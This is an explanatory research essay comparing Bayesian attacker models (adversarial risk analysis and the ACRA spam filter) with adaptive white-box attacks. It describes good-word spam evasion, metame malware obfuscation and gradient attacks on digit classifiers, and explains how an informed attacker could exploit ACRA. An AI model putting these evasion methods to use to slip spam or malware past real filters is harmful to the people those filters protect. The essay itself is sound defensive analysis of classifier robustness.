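# Bayesian attacker uncertainty and adaptive white-box attacks on machine learning

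## What are a Bayesian attacker model and an adaptive white-box attack?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defenses against those attacks. It covers spam filters, fraud detectors, malware scanners and chatbot safeguards, because someone gains when these systems make mistakes. Defenders have to make assumptions about the attacker they are preparing for, and researchers disagree about which assumptions to make.

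A Bayesian attacker model, or attacker distribution, gives the probability of each action an attacker might take. Bayesian statisticians derive these probabilities from others about what the attacker wants, believes and can do, then choose the defense that does best on average. In an adaptive white-box attack, the attacker has access to the model, its parameters and the defense around it, and designs the attack after the defense is finished. Researchers who specialize in breaking defenses test them this way and count the attacks that still work. A defense designed with a Bayesian attacker model may do badly under this kind of test.

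### Evasion: one harmless word

An evasion attack changes an input at the time of use so that a trained model misjudges it. The model stays as it was. (Tampering with the training data is a different attack, called poisoning.)

Spam filters were among the earliest targets. A naive Bayes filter, a standard type, learns from old mail how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate messages. It gives a new message starting odds of being spam, then multiplies them, for each word it finds, by the ratio of the word's frequency in spam to its frequency in legitimate mail. Suppose the filter gives an advertisement for pills nine-to-one odds of being spam, a probability of 90%. If the spammer adds the word "seminar" at the bottom, and that word is ten times as common in legitimate mail as in spam, the odds drop to 0.9 to one and the probability to 47%. A filter that blocks at 50% then lets the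 message through with the advertisement intact.

Lowd and Meek described this trick in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005) as one of spammers' most common techniques. In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues measured the effect of a single good word. They trained a naive Bayes filter on a public collection of emails, then let an attacker add one word to each spam message. Accuracy fell from 88.6% to 76.1%. The share of spam that the filter missed rose from 19% to 50%, though it varied widely over 100 random splits of the data (a standard deviation of 25 points). Results for legitimate mail did not change, since the attacker had no reason to alter it.

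Image classifiers are vulnerable to the same kind of attack. In a second demonstration, Rios Insua and colleagues took a network that classified 99% of handwritten digits correctly and cut its accuracy to 62% with the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel slightly in whichever direction raises the model's error. In one example, a person still sees a 2 in the altered image, but the network classifies it as a 7. The attacker needs to know the network's architecture and weights to compute those directions, and he may not.

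### What the attacker knows, and what he does with it

Attacks are usually classified by how much the attacker knows, on a scale from white-box to black-box. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals but may be able to send it inputs and see the outputs. Gray-box attacks cover everything in between, such as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters. A draft successor that NIST (2026) released for comment in November addresses attacks on AI agents and still classifies attackers by their goals, capabilities and knowledge.

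With white-box access, the spammer can sort the filter's vocabulary by its ratios and take the best word from the top of the list. With black-box access, he has to send test messages and see which arrive. If he gets no feedback, he has to guess which words sound like office mail. Knowing less about the filter means more work for him, but often not much more. NIST reports that recent black-box methods can evade classifiers with fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can also train a substitute model, attack it with full knowledge, and use the result against the real target.

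*Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes a gray-box level it calls the translucent box. The attacker knows the architecture, the training algorithm, the distribution of the training data and the defense mechanism, and lacks only the exact parameters. This is close to what a competent outsider might reconstruct. The paper recommends testing defenses at this level as well as the white-box level, while acknowledging that the white-box attacker is strictly stronger.

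"Adaptive" describes how the attacker uses this knowledge. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker designs after the defense is completely specified, using knowledge of that defense and limited only by the threat model (the stated rules about what the attacker may see and change). If the defender then changes the defense, the old attack is no longer adaptive and the attacker has to design a new one.

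How much an attacker knows about a model is separate from whether he adapts to its defense. Suppose a defender patches her spam filter to ignore the fifty most useful good words. A spammer who has a complete copy of the original filter but hasn't heard about the patch will keep adding "seminar" to his messages. Machine-learning papers call him an oblivious attacker, and some have reported "white-box" security after testing only against this kind of attacker. *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (2018) says such results are not useful because any serious attacker would consider that a defense might be in place. The same paper points out that even a black-box attacker may know that a defense exists and lack only its parameters. A spammer in that position could guess that the obvious words no longer work and start with obscure ones, which would be an adaptive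 attack without white-box access.

The meaning of "adaptive" varies. NIST includes adaptive attacks in its definition of white-box attacks. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (2018), a survey, calls a black-box attacker "adaptive" if he can query the target model, whether or not he has studied the defense. In the strict sense, an adaptive white-box attacker must have full knowledge and design the attack around it. Most researchers who test defenses now treat this kind of attack as the standard. There is a separate dispute about whether real attackers ever fit this description.

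### Adversarial risk analysis

The most developed method for building an attacker distribution is adversarial risk analysis (ARA). ARA papers call the defender "she" and the attacker "he", which helps keep the two apart. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020) traces ARA's purpose to the everyday advice that, before asking the boss for a raise, you should work out what he values and how he will decide. ARA turns this into a calculation. It is used to work out what the defender should do given her own beliefs, not to solve both parties' problems at once.

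The spam filter again serves to show the steps. The defender begins by writing down the spammer's decision problem. He can send his message as it is, add one good word, or add two. A delivered message is worth *v* to him, and each added word costs him *c*, since padding makes the advertisement less persuasive. He believes that the filter will catch the plain message with probability 0.8, the message with one good word with probability 0.5, and the one with two with probability 0.4. His expected gains are therefore

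- 0.2*v* for the plain message,
- 0.5*v* − *c* with one word,
- 0.6*v* − 2*c* with two words.

If the defender knew *c* and *v*, she could simply look up the largest of the three. She doesn't, so she replaces the unknown ratio *c*/*v* with a random one. Suppose she considers every value between 0 and 0.5 equally likely. She draws a value, solves the spammer's problem for it, notes which action wins, and repeats this thousands of times. The share of draws in which an action wins is her probability that the spammer will take it:

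| Cost of a word as a share of *v* | The spammer's best action | Defender's probability |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.1 | add two words | 0.2 |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | add one word | 0.4 |
| above 0.3 | send the plain message | 0.4 |

In an example this small, the defender could work out the answer directly from the inequalities. With thousands of possible attacks and several unknown quantities, she has to simulate the attacker's decisions and count how often he chooses each attack. *Adversarial classification* (Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues, 2018) uses this method in ACRA, an ARA-based classifier. The defender uses the resulting probabilities to estimate how likely an incoming message is to be disguised spam, then chooses the classification with the highest expected utility.

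The toy example fixes the spammer's beliefs about the filter at 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4, but the defender does not know those either. She should model them as random too, which Naveiro and colleagues concede is the delicate part. What the spammer expects from the filter depends on what he thinks the defender expects from him, which depends on what he thinks she thinks he believes, and so on with no natural end. In practice, the analyst stops at the level where she has no information left and puts a vague distribution there. Banks and colleagues add that she may not know how her opponent makes decisions. He might calculate an equilibrium, follow a rule of thumb or choose at random, and she can assign probabilities to these possibilities as well.

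Rios Insua and colleagues tie whether the defender's distribution over attacks changes with her defense to what the attacker knows. They model a black-box attack as a game in which both sides choose without seeing the other's choice, so the defender needs only *p*(*a*), her probability for each attack *a*. This is a fixed attacker model, which stays the same whatever defense she deploys. They model a white-box attack as a game in which the attacker sees her defense *d* and then responds, so she needs a response model, *p*(*a*|*d*), with a separate set of probabilities for each defense she might deploy. The gray-box case is like the white-box one, except that the defender has some private information and the attacker has to form beliefs about it.

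ARA originated outside machine learning and has uses in other fields. *Adversarial Graph Traversal* (2026), for example, applies it to choosing a convoy's route through a city during an insurgency.

### Why its authors reject common knowledge

ARA rejects standard game theory's assumption of common knowledge, which is that both sides know each other's aims and beliefs, know that they know them, and so on without limit. According to Naveiro and colleagues, the pioneering model of spam filtering as a game, which Dalvi and colleagues published in 2004, let each player know all of the other's parameters. Under that assumption, the probabilities in the table above become 0 or 1. For example, if *c*/*v* is 0.2 and the defender knows it, the spammer adds one word with probability 1.

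The main objection is that people in security conflicts hide exactly this information, as a fraudster hides his costs. A standard game-theory tool for private information gives each player a "type" that the other cannot see, but the players must share the same prior probabilities over the types and know that they share them. Banks and colleagues give the example of a three-person auction, where two bidders may well hold different opinions about what the item is worth to the third and keep those opinions to themselves. They also complain that equilibrium solutions are often sensitive to small errors in these inputs, and that assuming the most damaging possible opponent leads to expensive protection against people who are often less ruthless or less calculating. They admit that none of these criticisms is decisive.

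The hiding argument seems right, but it concerns what the defender knows about the attacker, whereas "white-box" describes what the attacker knows about the defender. In their treatment of the white-box game, Rios Insua and colleagues note that the attacker doesn't need to know the defender's judgments, because he can see what she did, but that the remaining common-knowledge condition requires her to know his. Somebody can therefore reject common knowledge entirely and still accept that the attacker has a full copy of the filter.

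The ARA authors often doubt both. *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks* (Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues, 2020) says it is debatable whether the attacker knows the model and its parameters in most security settings, and Rios Insua and colleagues say that attackers almost never do, except perhaps for insiders. The doubt is about as old as the field. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, had already called the assumption of a perfectly informed attacker unrealistic, and studied how an attacker could learn enough about a classifier to beat it. Still, the claim that attackers lack full knowledge of the model is a separate one and needs its own evidence, which an argument about secretive fraudsters does not supply.

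### Three things called uncertainty

In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the journal version of the ARA work, Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2023) promise "more robust inferences" from modeling uncertainty about the opponent. Other defenses are called "Bayesian" or "probabilistic" for different reasons, and evidence about one kind of defense does not apply to another.

A Bayesian neural network expresses uncertainty about the model's weights. Training data never pin the weights *β* down completely, so instead of settling on one best set the network keeps a distribution over them and averages its predictions:

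*p*(*y*|*x*, data) = ∫ *p*(*y*|*x*, *β*) *p*(*β*|data) d*β*

This formula does not refer to an attacker, and the same average would make sense for a model that classifies bird photographs. Gallego and colleagues use this average in their classifier and, in a separate step, average over the attacker's unknown utilities and beliefs, so a single system can account for both kinds of uncertainty.

Adding randomness to a defense is different because it creates uncertainty for the attacker, not the defender. The defender might add random noise to each input before classifying it, or randomly pick one of several filters for each message. She chose the odds herself, and the attacker can know them too without knowing the result of the next draw.

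An attacker distribution, by contrast, represents the defender's uncertainty about a person. Better information about spammers would reduce that uncertainty, but more ordinary training data would not. The attacker may also be able to read the distribution. Suppose the spammer in the example above obtains the filter, including its table. The defender's list of attacks stops at two added words, so the filter assigns zero probability to spam with three added words and classifies it as legitimate mail. The spammer therefore adds three. The defender can include his new knowledge in her model and solve his problem again, but this produces a new filter, which he can also read. How useful is an attacker distribution if the attacker can read the whole defense, including the distribution?

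## How does a classifier built on an attacker distribution work, and what was it tested against?

What a spammer gains by reading a filter's attacker distribution depends on how the filter uses it. ACRA, the spam filter that Naveiro and colleagues built with ARA, is a good example to examine because they published its formulas and code and described the attacker in their experiments in enough detail to work out what he knew.

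### Summing over possible originals

A naive Bayes filter computes how often spam looks like the message it received. If spammers edit their mail, this is the wrong quantity, because the original message may have been different. For each original the spammer might have started with, ACRA computes how often spam looks like that original, weights the result by the probability that the spammer would have turned it into the received message, and adds up the results.

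Call the received message *x′* and a possible original *x*, and write + for spam and − for legitimate mail. The defender first trains an ordinary filter on mail that she assumes nobody has tampered with. This gives her the overall shares of spam and legitimate mail, *p*(+) and *p*(−), and the probability of any given message within each class, *p*(*x*|+) and *p*(*x*|−). She also needs *p*(*x*→*x′*|*x*, +), her probability that a spammer with the message *x* will edit it into *x′*. If all mistakes are equally bad, she flags the message as spam when

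*p*(+) Σ *p*(*x*→*x′*|*x*, +) *p*(*x*|+) > *p*(−) *p*(*x′*|−)

The sum runs over every *x* that could have become *x′*. The right-hand side has no sum because Naveiro and colleagues assume that nobody edits legitimate mail. If some mistakes are worse than others, the defender multiplies the left side by her loss from letting spam through and the right side by her loss from blocking legitimate mail.

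Take the pill advertisement again, with its nine-to-one odds of being spam, and suppose that "seminar" appears in 10% of legitimate mail and 1% of spam. Naive Bayes lowers the odds to 0.9 to one, as before. Under ACRA, two kinds of spam could have produced this message:

- An advertisement that contained "seminar" all along (1% of them), which the spammer left alone. Say the defender gives that a probability of 0.4.
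- An advertisement without the word (99%), to which he added it. Say she gives that a probability of 0.1.

The sum is 0.01 × 0.4 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.103, almost exactly the 0.1 for legitimate mail, so the odds stay at about nine to one. The good word no longer helps the spammer, because the defender expected him to add it. (A third possible original, a message about seminars to which he added "pills", gets a weight of about zero, since no spammer would do that.)

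### Simulating the spammer's choice

The 0.4 and 0.1 in this example are made up. ACRA computes such numbers by simulating the spammer's decision many times, as in the toy table in the first section, but its simulation is more complex.

The defender first models what the attacker wants. In the spam experiment, she draws the value the spammer places on a delivered message from a distribution with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and uses the same distribution for his loss when she catches one. Each added word reduces his gain by an amount she draws from between 0.4 and 0.6. An exponential function then turns his net gain into utility, exp(*ρ* × net gain), with *ρ* also between 0.4 and 0.6. The spammer therefore prefers a risky chance at a large gain to a safe, moderate one. With all these quantities at their middle values, a word is worth adding if it raises the chance of delivery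 from 10% to just over 13%, so nearly every spammer in the simulation will want to add something.

What he believes about the filter is harder, because of the endless regress of beliefs about beliefs. Naveiro and colleagues cut it short with a heuristic. For each message he might send, they compute

*r* = *S* / (*S* + *L*)

where *L* is the right-hand side of the decision rule and *S* is the left-hand side with every attack probability set to 1. In other words, *r* is the probability that the message is spam if every spam message that could have been edited into this one counts in full, however unlikely the edit. It is a crude stand-in for what the finished filter would compute.

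The defender then treats the spammer's estimate of his chance of being caught as a random draw from a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1, with mean *r*. The parameter *k* sets the variance as a share of the largest variance at which the distribution still has a single peak. A defender who thinks she knows her spammer well picks a small *k*. If *r* is 0.8, the standard deviation is about 5 percentage points when *k* = 0.1 and about 15 when *k* = 0.9.

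With these pieces in place, the simulation for one possible original goes as follows:

1. Draw the spammer's gain, loss, cost per word and *ρ*.
2. For each edit he could make, draw his belief about detection from its beta distribution.
3. Compute his expected utility for each edit and note which is highest.
4. Repeat 1,000 times. The share of runs in which an edit comes out on top is the probability that he makes it.

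The defender does this for every possible original of every message she receives. The filter in the experiment tracks 54 words. If a message contains 15 of them and the spammer could have added at most one, there are 16 possible originals: the message itself and the 15 versions with one of those words removed. For each original, she simulates 1,000 spammers who choose among about 40 edits, so classifying one email takes about 640,000 comparisons. If the spammer could change any number of the words, he would have 2<sup>54</sup> possible edits, which is too many to compare.

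Naveiro and colleagues cap the number of added words for this reason. They also try summing over a random sample of the originals. Using half of the originals lowers accuracy only from 91.9% to 90.5% and halves the median time per message. Using a tenth lowers accuracy to 84.1%.

### Results on spam

The main experiment uses the one-word attack that cut naive Bayes's accuracy from 88.6% to 76.1%. The mail comes from Spambase, which contains 4,601 emails, 1,813 of them spam. Naveiro and colleagues held back a quarter of it for testing. With *k* at 0.1, ACRA classified 91.9% of the attacked mail correctly. It missed 17.7% of the spam, while naive Bayes missed 50%.

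They also let the attacker add two words, on three collections, with ACRA summing over half the possible originals:

| Collection | ACRA accuracy | Naive Bayes accuracy | Spam that ACRA missed | Spam that naive Bayes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase | 90.4% | 72.4% | 18.7% | 60.1% |
| Enron-Spam | 82.4% | 53.4% | 30.5% | 100% |
| Ling-Spam | 95.8% | 80.0% | 5.7% | 100% |

These gains are large and show that ACRA works against this attacker. On two of the collections, two good words were enough to defeat naive Bayes completely.

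ACRA did better on attacked mail than naive Bayes did on clean mail, which is odd because attacks are supposed to make the problem harder. Naveiro and colleagues mention an idea from earlier work, that allowing for an adversary acts as a regularizer (something that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely). They also give a more specific explanation, which seems to me more important for what follows.

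Most of the gain comes from legitimate mail. ACRA wrongly flagged 1.9% of it, while naive Bayes flagged 6.6% in the two-word experiment. The defender in these experiments assumes that a spammer will almost never send a message unedited, because adding a word takes so little effort. When a message looks like undisguised spam, she therefore multiplies its spam score by the small probability that a spammer would have left it unedited. Many of these messages are legitimate mail containing a few suspicious words, and they now get through. This improvement depends on spammers continuing to edit their messages.

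### Malware, and sampling the originals

Redondo and Ríos Insua (2019), in *Protecting from Malware Obfuscation Attacks through Adversarial Risk Analysis*, extended the method to malware. They generated attacks with metame, an open-source tool that changes a program's code but not its behavior, for example by replacing some "xor" instructions with "sub" instructions. They trained naive Bayes on ordinary malware and harmless Windows programs, and its accuracy fell by about 31% when they tested it on malware that metame had rewritten. Their version of ACRA beat the best naive Bayes variant they could find, and did so again when they multiplied the penalty for missing malware by six.

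This test is useful because nobody designed the attacker to fit the model. The defender assumes that a malware author picks the edit least likely to be detected, can make it without penalty, and only ever adds features to the program. Metame chooses its edits without using a classifier, and it removes instructions as well as adding them. The defense still helped, which suggests that an attacker distribution can be useful even if its details are wrong. However, Metame makes the same kinds of changes regardless of the filter, so this is an oblivious attack.

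The numbers also warrant some caution, because Redondo and Ríos Insua tried many combinations of settings and reported the best results. They give the variance of the beta distribution as 0.25, which no beta distribution can reach. Perhaps they meant a share of the maximum variance, like *k* in ACRA.

Rios Insua and colleagues point out another limitation of ACRA, which is that it needs *p*(*x*|+), the probability of a complete message among spam. Naive Bayes can supply this by treating words as unrelated, but many better classifiers can't, because they estimate only the probability of spam given the message.

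AB-ACRA, the successor that Gallego and colleagues developed, gets at the originals by sampling. It uses approximate Bayesian computation, a general technique for cases where a process is easy to simulate but its probabilities are hard to write down. The defender draws an input from clean data, simulates an attacker who has it in his hands, and lets him make his best edit. If the result is close enough to the input she actually received, she keeps the original. Otherwise she throws it away and draws another. The originals she keeps are approximately a sample from *p*(*x*|*x′*), the distribution of what the input might have been before anyone touched it. She can then run an ordinary classifier on each of them and average:

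*p*(*y*|*x′*) ≈ (1/*N*) Σ *p*(*y*|*x*ₙ)

Here *y* is the class, and *x*₁ to *x*ₙ in the sum are the *N* originals she kept. She chooses how close is "close enough". If the setting is too strict, she throws away nearly every draw, and if it is too loose, she averages over originals that have little to do with the input she is classifying.

The 2020 manuscript of *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks. A Bayesian Approach* describes the ability to sample as a key ingredient of the framework. The version published in *Statistical Science* in 2024 presents the sampler as an initial procedure for use while the classifier is in operation, then turns to a training-time method for large problems, which a later section covers.

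### What the "worst case adversary" knows

Naveiro and colleagues tested ACRA against an attacker much weaker than one who has the filter and searches for its mistakes. They call their attacker "a worst case adversary", which a reader who comes from research on broken defenses would take to mean the stronger kind.

The attacker has fixed utilities: 5 for a delivered message, a loss of 5 for one that the defender catches, 0.5 for each added word and a *ρ* of 0.5. These are the means of the distributions that the defender uses for him, and her uncertainty about what a delivered message is worth to him is only 2% of the value. The main experiment therefore tests ACRA with a defender who knows her attacker very well, although ACRA is meant to help one who doesn't.

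Naveiro and colleagues consider the attacker the worst case because he knows the "true value" of his expected probability of being caught. They explain later in the paper that they set his parameters to the expected values of the defender's distributions. For his belief about being caught, the expected value is *r*, the heuristic with every attack probability set to 1. He maximizes his utility against *r*, which is not what the deployed filter computes.

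Two details in the paper support this reading. The first is that the attacker still reasons about his probability of being caught. ACRA gives the same message the same verdict every time, apart from a little simulation noise. An attacker with a copy of the filter could therefore run it on each candidate message, and his probability of being caught would be close to 0 or 1.

Naveiro and colleagues ran ACRA with ten values of *k*, which amounts to ten different filters. They remark that the results for naive Bayes on attacked mail obviously don't depend on *k*, which can only be true if the attacked messages were the same each time. An attacker optimizing against the deployed filter would have written different messages for different filters.

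The attacker is partly aware of the defense, because *r* allows for a defender who knows that spammers edit their mail. But he doesn't know which edits she considers likely, and that part of the defense comes from the attacker distribution.

Naveiro and colleagues also tested what happens when the defender is wrong about the attacker. They moved the attacker's beliefs about detection away from the values the defender assumed, first with draws from a beta distribution and then by adding a uniformly distributed error. ACRA's accuracy stayed above 89% in the first test and above 87% in the second, for every combination of the defender's assumed uncertainty and the attacker's actual deviation. They also compared ACRA with a game-theoretic version of the filter, in which the defender treats the attacker's beliefs as known. The two did about equally well when the attacker behaved as expected and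 the defender assumed little uncertainty. ACRA did better when the attacker deviated a lot, and somewhat worse when the defender overestimated the uncertainty.

This is decent evidence for their main claim, that a distribution over the attacker's beliefs is safer than a single guess. It provides little evidence about an informed attacker, because the errors are random. Random noise in a spammer's estimates makes him more confused about the filter, and his mistakes lead him toward its weak points only by luck.

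### The test that is missing

An adaptive white-box test of ACRA would be simple to run. In the one-word experiment, a spammer can send his message unchanged or add one of at most 54 words, so he has at most 55 options. He can run the deployed filter on all of them and send any that it classifies as legitimate. If he can add up to two words, he has fewer than 1,500 options. Trying every option would show whether any allowed attack works, whereas researchers who attack image classifiers often have to argue about whether a stronger attack exists. The test set contains about 450 spam messages, so the one-word search would take at most 25,000 classifications for each split of the data.

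Apart from simulation noise, ACRA's miss rate in such a test could not be lower than the 17.7% in the original experiment, because the options always include the message that the original attacker chose. How much higher it would be is unknown. The same is true of naive Bayes and its 50% miss rate, so ACRA's miss rate might still be much lower than that of naive Bayes.

There are reasons to expect some damage, and the pill advertisement shows a possible source. Suppose the word "agenda" is as common as "seminar" in both kinds of mail, but the defender's simulated spammers never choose it. If "agenda" turns up in an advertisement, the only explanation the model allows is that the word was already there and the spammer left the message unchanged. The sum is then 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.004, and the odds of spam fall to 0.36 to one. Naive Bayes would have given 0.9 to one, so for this word ACRA is easier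 to fool than the filter it replaces.

Naveiro and colleagues suggest a partial fix for probabilities of zero: adding one to the count for every edit. With 1,000 simulations, an edit that never wins then gets a probability of about one in a thousand. This stops the filter from ruling out any edit, but a spammer who can read the probabilities could still look for words with low ones.

The spammer might not need to add a good word. The defender multiplies the odds that an undisguised advertisement is spam by her probability that a spammer would send it unedited. If that probability is 0.4, nine-to-one odds fall to 3.6 to one, and she still blocks it. If it is one in twenty, they fall to 0.45 to one, and the advertisement gets through. The more strongly her model predicts that spammers will disguise their mail, the more a spammer gains by not doing so. Real naive Bayes filters often produce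 odds of thousands to one, which would still be high enough to block the advertisement, so this trick would work only on milder ones. The published results don't show how many of those there are, because Naveiro and colleagues report ACRA's performance only on the attacked test set.

An adaptive test could also change which settings look best. In the published experiments, accuracy falls as *k* rises, so the defender seems to do best when she is confident about what the spammer believes. But a larger *k* spreads her probabilities over more edits and leaves fewer words that she considers very unlikely. A less confident defender might therefore do better against an attacker who searches for such words.

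The underlying problem is that ACRA's attack probabilities do not change when the defender deploys ACRA. They describe a spammer who keeps reasoning about *r* whatever she does, so in practice the attacker model is fixed. Naveiro and colleagues suggest extending the method to repeated play, so that the defender could learn the spammer's utilities and beliefs from his behavior. This would help her catch up with a spammer who had switched to "agenda", but only after some of his mail had got through.

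No independent adaptive test of ACRA or AB-ACRA seems to have been published, although the code for the spam experiment is public. The closest work, *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025), shares two authors with the original work. It criticizes the AB-ACRA sampler for scaling poorly as the number of features grows, and tests two related defenses on handwritten digits. When an image arrives, these defenses weight each training image by the probability that an attacker would have turned it into the image received. They then use those weights to average a Bayesian neural network's predictions for the training images. One version also uses the new image to update the distribution over the network's parameters.

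The attacks were gradient-based, like those researchers use against neural networks, and Arce and colleagues describe them as strong white-box attacks. A 50-step attack cut the undefended network's accuracy from 96% to 6%. Accuracy fell from 89% to 81% with the updating defense and from 87% to 77% with the simpler one. Both defenses did better under that attack than any other in the comparison, but they lost some accuracy on clean images and their probabilities were badly calibrated. Poor calibration is especially a problem for ARA, because a defender who maximizes expected utility relies on the probabilities themselves.

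It is also unclear how much the attacker knew here. In the main text, Arce and colleagues don't specify whether the attacker computed gradients through the whole defense, including the reweighting of training images, or only through the underlying network. If only through the network, the attack targeted a system that the defender hadn't deployed. That could explain why moving from a one-step to a 50-step attack reduced the undefended network's accuracy from 32% to 6%, but the updating defense's only from 83% to 81%. The defense may also have held up because small changes to one input have little effect on an average over thousands of training images. An attack through the complete defense would distinguish the two explanations.

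## What does decision theory say when the attacker can see the defense?

ACRA's defender uses the same attack probabilities whatever filter she deploys, but ARA doesn't require this. Rios Insua and colleagues' template for white-box attacks uses a response model, *p*(*a*|*d*), which gives the probability of attack *a* against defense *d*. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, with the defender as leader and the attacker as follower. For each candidate defense, the defender simulates the attacker's choices to get *p*(*a*|*d*), then averages her loss, *L*(*d*, *a*), over them. She deploys the defense that minimizes this average, Σ *p*(*a*|*d*) *L*(*d*, *a*), whereas with a fixed attacker model she would minimize Σ *p*(*a*) *L*(*d*, *a*).

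A fixed model of the attacker and a response model can rank the same defenses differently. Suppose a defender trains her spam filter to recognize padded advertisements. Under the fixed model, spammers keep padding, and she counts all the extra spam she catches as a gain. Under the response model, some of them switch to another trick, and she has to subtract the spam they get through with it.

A Bayesian defender might also be certain that the attacker sees everything and wants only to maximize her loss. Her response model then puts probability 1 on the attack with the largest *L*(*d*, *a*) for each defense *d*, so she minimizes expected loss by choosing the minimax defense, the one with the smallest worst-case loss. She can therefore arrive at a minimax defense if her beliefs about how attackers respond are pessimistic enough, whereas a fixed attacker model can't represent any response to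 her defense.

Giving ACRA a response model would take more than a larger simulation, because the defender builds the filter from the attack probabilities, and those would now depend on the filter. She would need to find probabilities that stay the same when she builds the filter from them and then simulates spammers who can see it.

### How far off a fixed model can be

Take any fixed *p*(*a*). Let *d*<sub>B</sub> be the defense with the lowest expected loss under it (the Bayes-optimal defense), and let *d*<sub>M</sub> be the minimax defense. Then

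Σ *p*(*a*) *L*(*d*<sub>B</sub>, *a*) ≤ Σ *p*(*a*) *L*(*d*<sub>M</sub>, *a*) ≤ max<sub>*a*</sub> *L*(*d*<sub>M</sub>, *a*) ≤ max<sub>*a*</sub> *L*(*d*<sub>B</sub>, *a*)

The first inequality holds because *d*<sub>B</sub> has the lowest average loss of all defenses, including *d*<sub>M</sub>. The second holds because an average can't exceed the largest value in it. The third holds because *d*<sub>M</sub> has the lowest worst-case loss of all defenses, including *d*<sub>B</sub>.

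The expression on the far left is the Bayes risk, which the defender computes. The expression on the far right is her loss if the attacker sees her defense and chooses the most damaging attack. The minimax loss lies between them. These inequalities hold for every fixed attacker model, even one estimated carefully from years of data. The defender's computed risk is therefore never higher than the loss a fully informed, hostile attacker could cause, and it may be much lower. The inequalities don't show how much lower, or how many real attackers are informed and hostile.

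### Two routes past a filter

Suppose spammers can either pad their text with good words (route A) or put the text in a picture (route B), and the defender can tune her filter to only one of these routes. A filter tuned to A misses 10% of the spam sent by route A and 80% of the spam sent by route B. These rates are reversed for a filter tuned to B. We ignore legitimate mail and define the defender's loss as the share of spam she misses.

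The defender's records suggest that 80% of spammers use route A. If she tunes the filter to A, she expects to miss 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 80% = 24% of the spam. If she tunes it to B, she expects to miss 66%, so she chooses A. A spammer who can see the filter then uses route B, and 80% of his messages get through.

She could instead flip a coin for each message to decide which filter to run. The spammer may know that she does this, as long as he can't see how the coin lands. Either route then succeeds half the time at 10% and half the time at 80%, which averages 45%. (This is per attempt. A spammer who can keep trying will do better.)

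| Defense | Misses on route A | Misses on route B | Misses if 80% use route A | Misses if attackers see the defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned to A | 10% | 80% | 24% | 80% |
| Tuned to B | 80% | 10% | 66% | 80% |
| Unseen coin flip | 45% | 45% | 45% | 45% |

In this example, the chain of inequalities is 24% ≤ 45% ≤ 80%, where 45% is the miss rate of the coin flip, the minimax defense. The gap widens as the defender grows more confident. If she thinks 95% of spammers use route A, her computed miss rate falls to 13.5%, but an informed spammer still gets 80% of his mail through.

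Tuning to A is still better than the coin flip if few enough attackers adapt. If a share *s* of attackers adapt and the others keep to their 80/20 split, tuning to A misses (1 − *s*) × 24% + *s* × 80% of the spam, which is below the coin flip's 45% only if *s* is less than 37.5%. If one attacker in ten adapts, the defender misses about 30% by tuning to A, and would miss another 15 percentage points with the minimax coin flip. If one in five adapts, a model that assumes a fixed attacker still leads her to the right choice, but it predicts that she will miss 24% of the spam when she should expect to miss 35%.

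In this example, the defender should either flip an even coin to choose the filter or always run filter A, depending only on whether *s* is above or below 37.5%. Her expected loss changes linearly as she moves the odds from one option to the other, so intermediate odds, such as running filter A on 70% of messages when a quarter of attackers adapt, are never better than both options.

Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, found much the same pattern for a defender with two classifiers, whatever their accuracy. Against targeted attacks, in which the attacker picks one input that a classifier gets wrong, the defender should choose each classifier with equal probability, even if one is more accurate. Against indiscriminate attacks, which affect a broad class of inputs, the defender should nearly always use only the better classifier.

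Their results also suggest that the two-route example makes the coin flip look more effective than it usually is. In their model, a targeted attack always fools the classifier it was aimed at, and also fools the other one unless the two disagree about the input. If they disagree on a share Δ of inputs and the defender picks each with equal probability, the attack succeeds with probability 1 − Δ/2. Two classifiers that are each wrong 5% of the time can disagree on at most 10% of inputs, so the attack works at least 95% of the time. The coin flip did well in the two-route example because each filter missed almost everything sent by the route that the other one covered, but good filters trained on the same mail tend to miss the same messages.

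### The least favorable prior

The defender's prior of 80% on route A gave her a Bayes risk of 24%. The highest Bayes risk is 45%, at a prior of 50%, which statisticians call the least favorable prior. It represents the mix of attacks that would hurt the defender most if she knew the mix and prepared for it as well as she could.

That 45% is also the minimax loss. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that the two losses are equal if both sides have finitely many options and can randomize over them. The game then has a saddle point, which is a defense and a distribution of attacks such that neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* treats the problem more generally and proves that, at a saddle point, the minimax choice is also Bayes-optimal against the worst-case distribution. *Bayesimax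 Theory* (2025) gives sufficient conditions for a saddle point and has the decision-maker choose from a set that includes randomized rules.

So the minimax defense is Bayes-optimal under the least favorable prior, but a cautious Bayesian who adopts that prior may still choose an unsafe defense. Under the 50% prior, tuning to A, tuning to B and flipping a coin all have an expected loss of 45%, so she has no reason to prefer the coin. If she tunes to A, an informed spammer gets 80% of his mail through, as before.

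Under a fixed attacker model, the expected loss of a random mixture of defenses is the average of their separate expected losses, so it can't be lower than that of the best single defense. A Bayesian defender with a fixed model therefore never needs to randomize, and she shouldn't if one defense is strictly best. Randomizing helps only by changing what the attacker chooses, and she has assumed that the attacker's choice is independent of hers.

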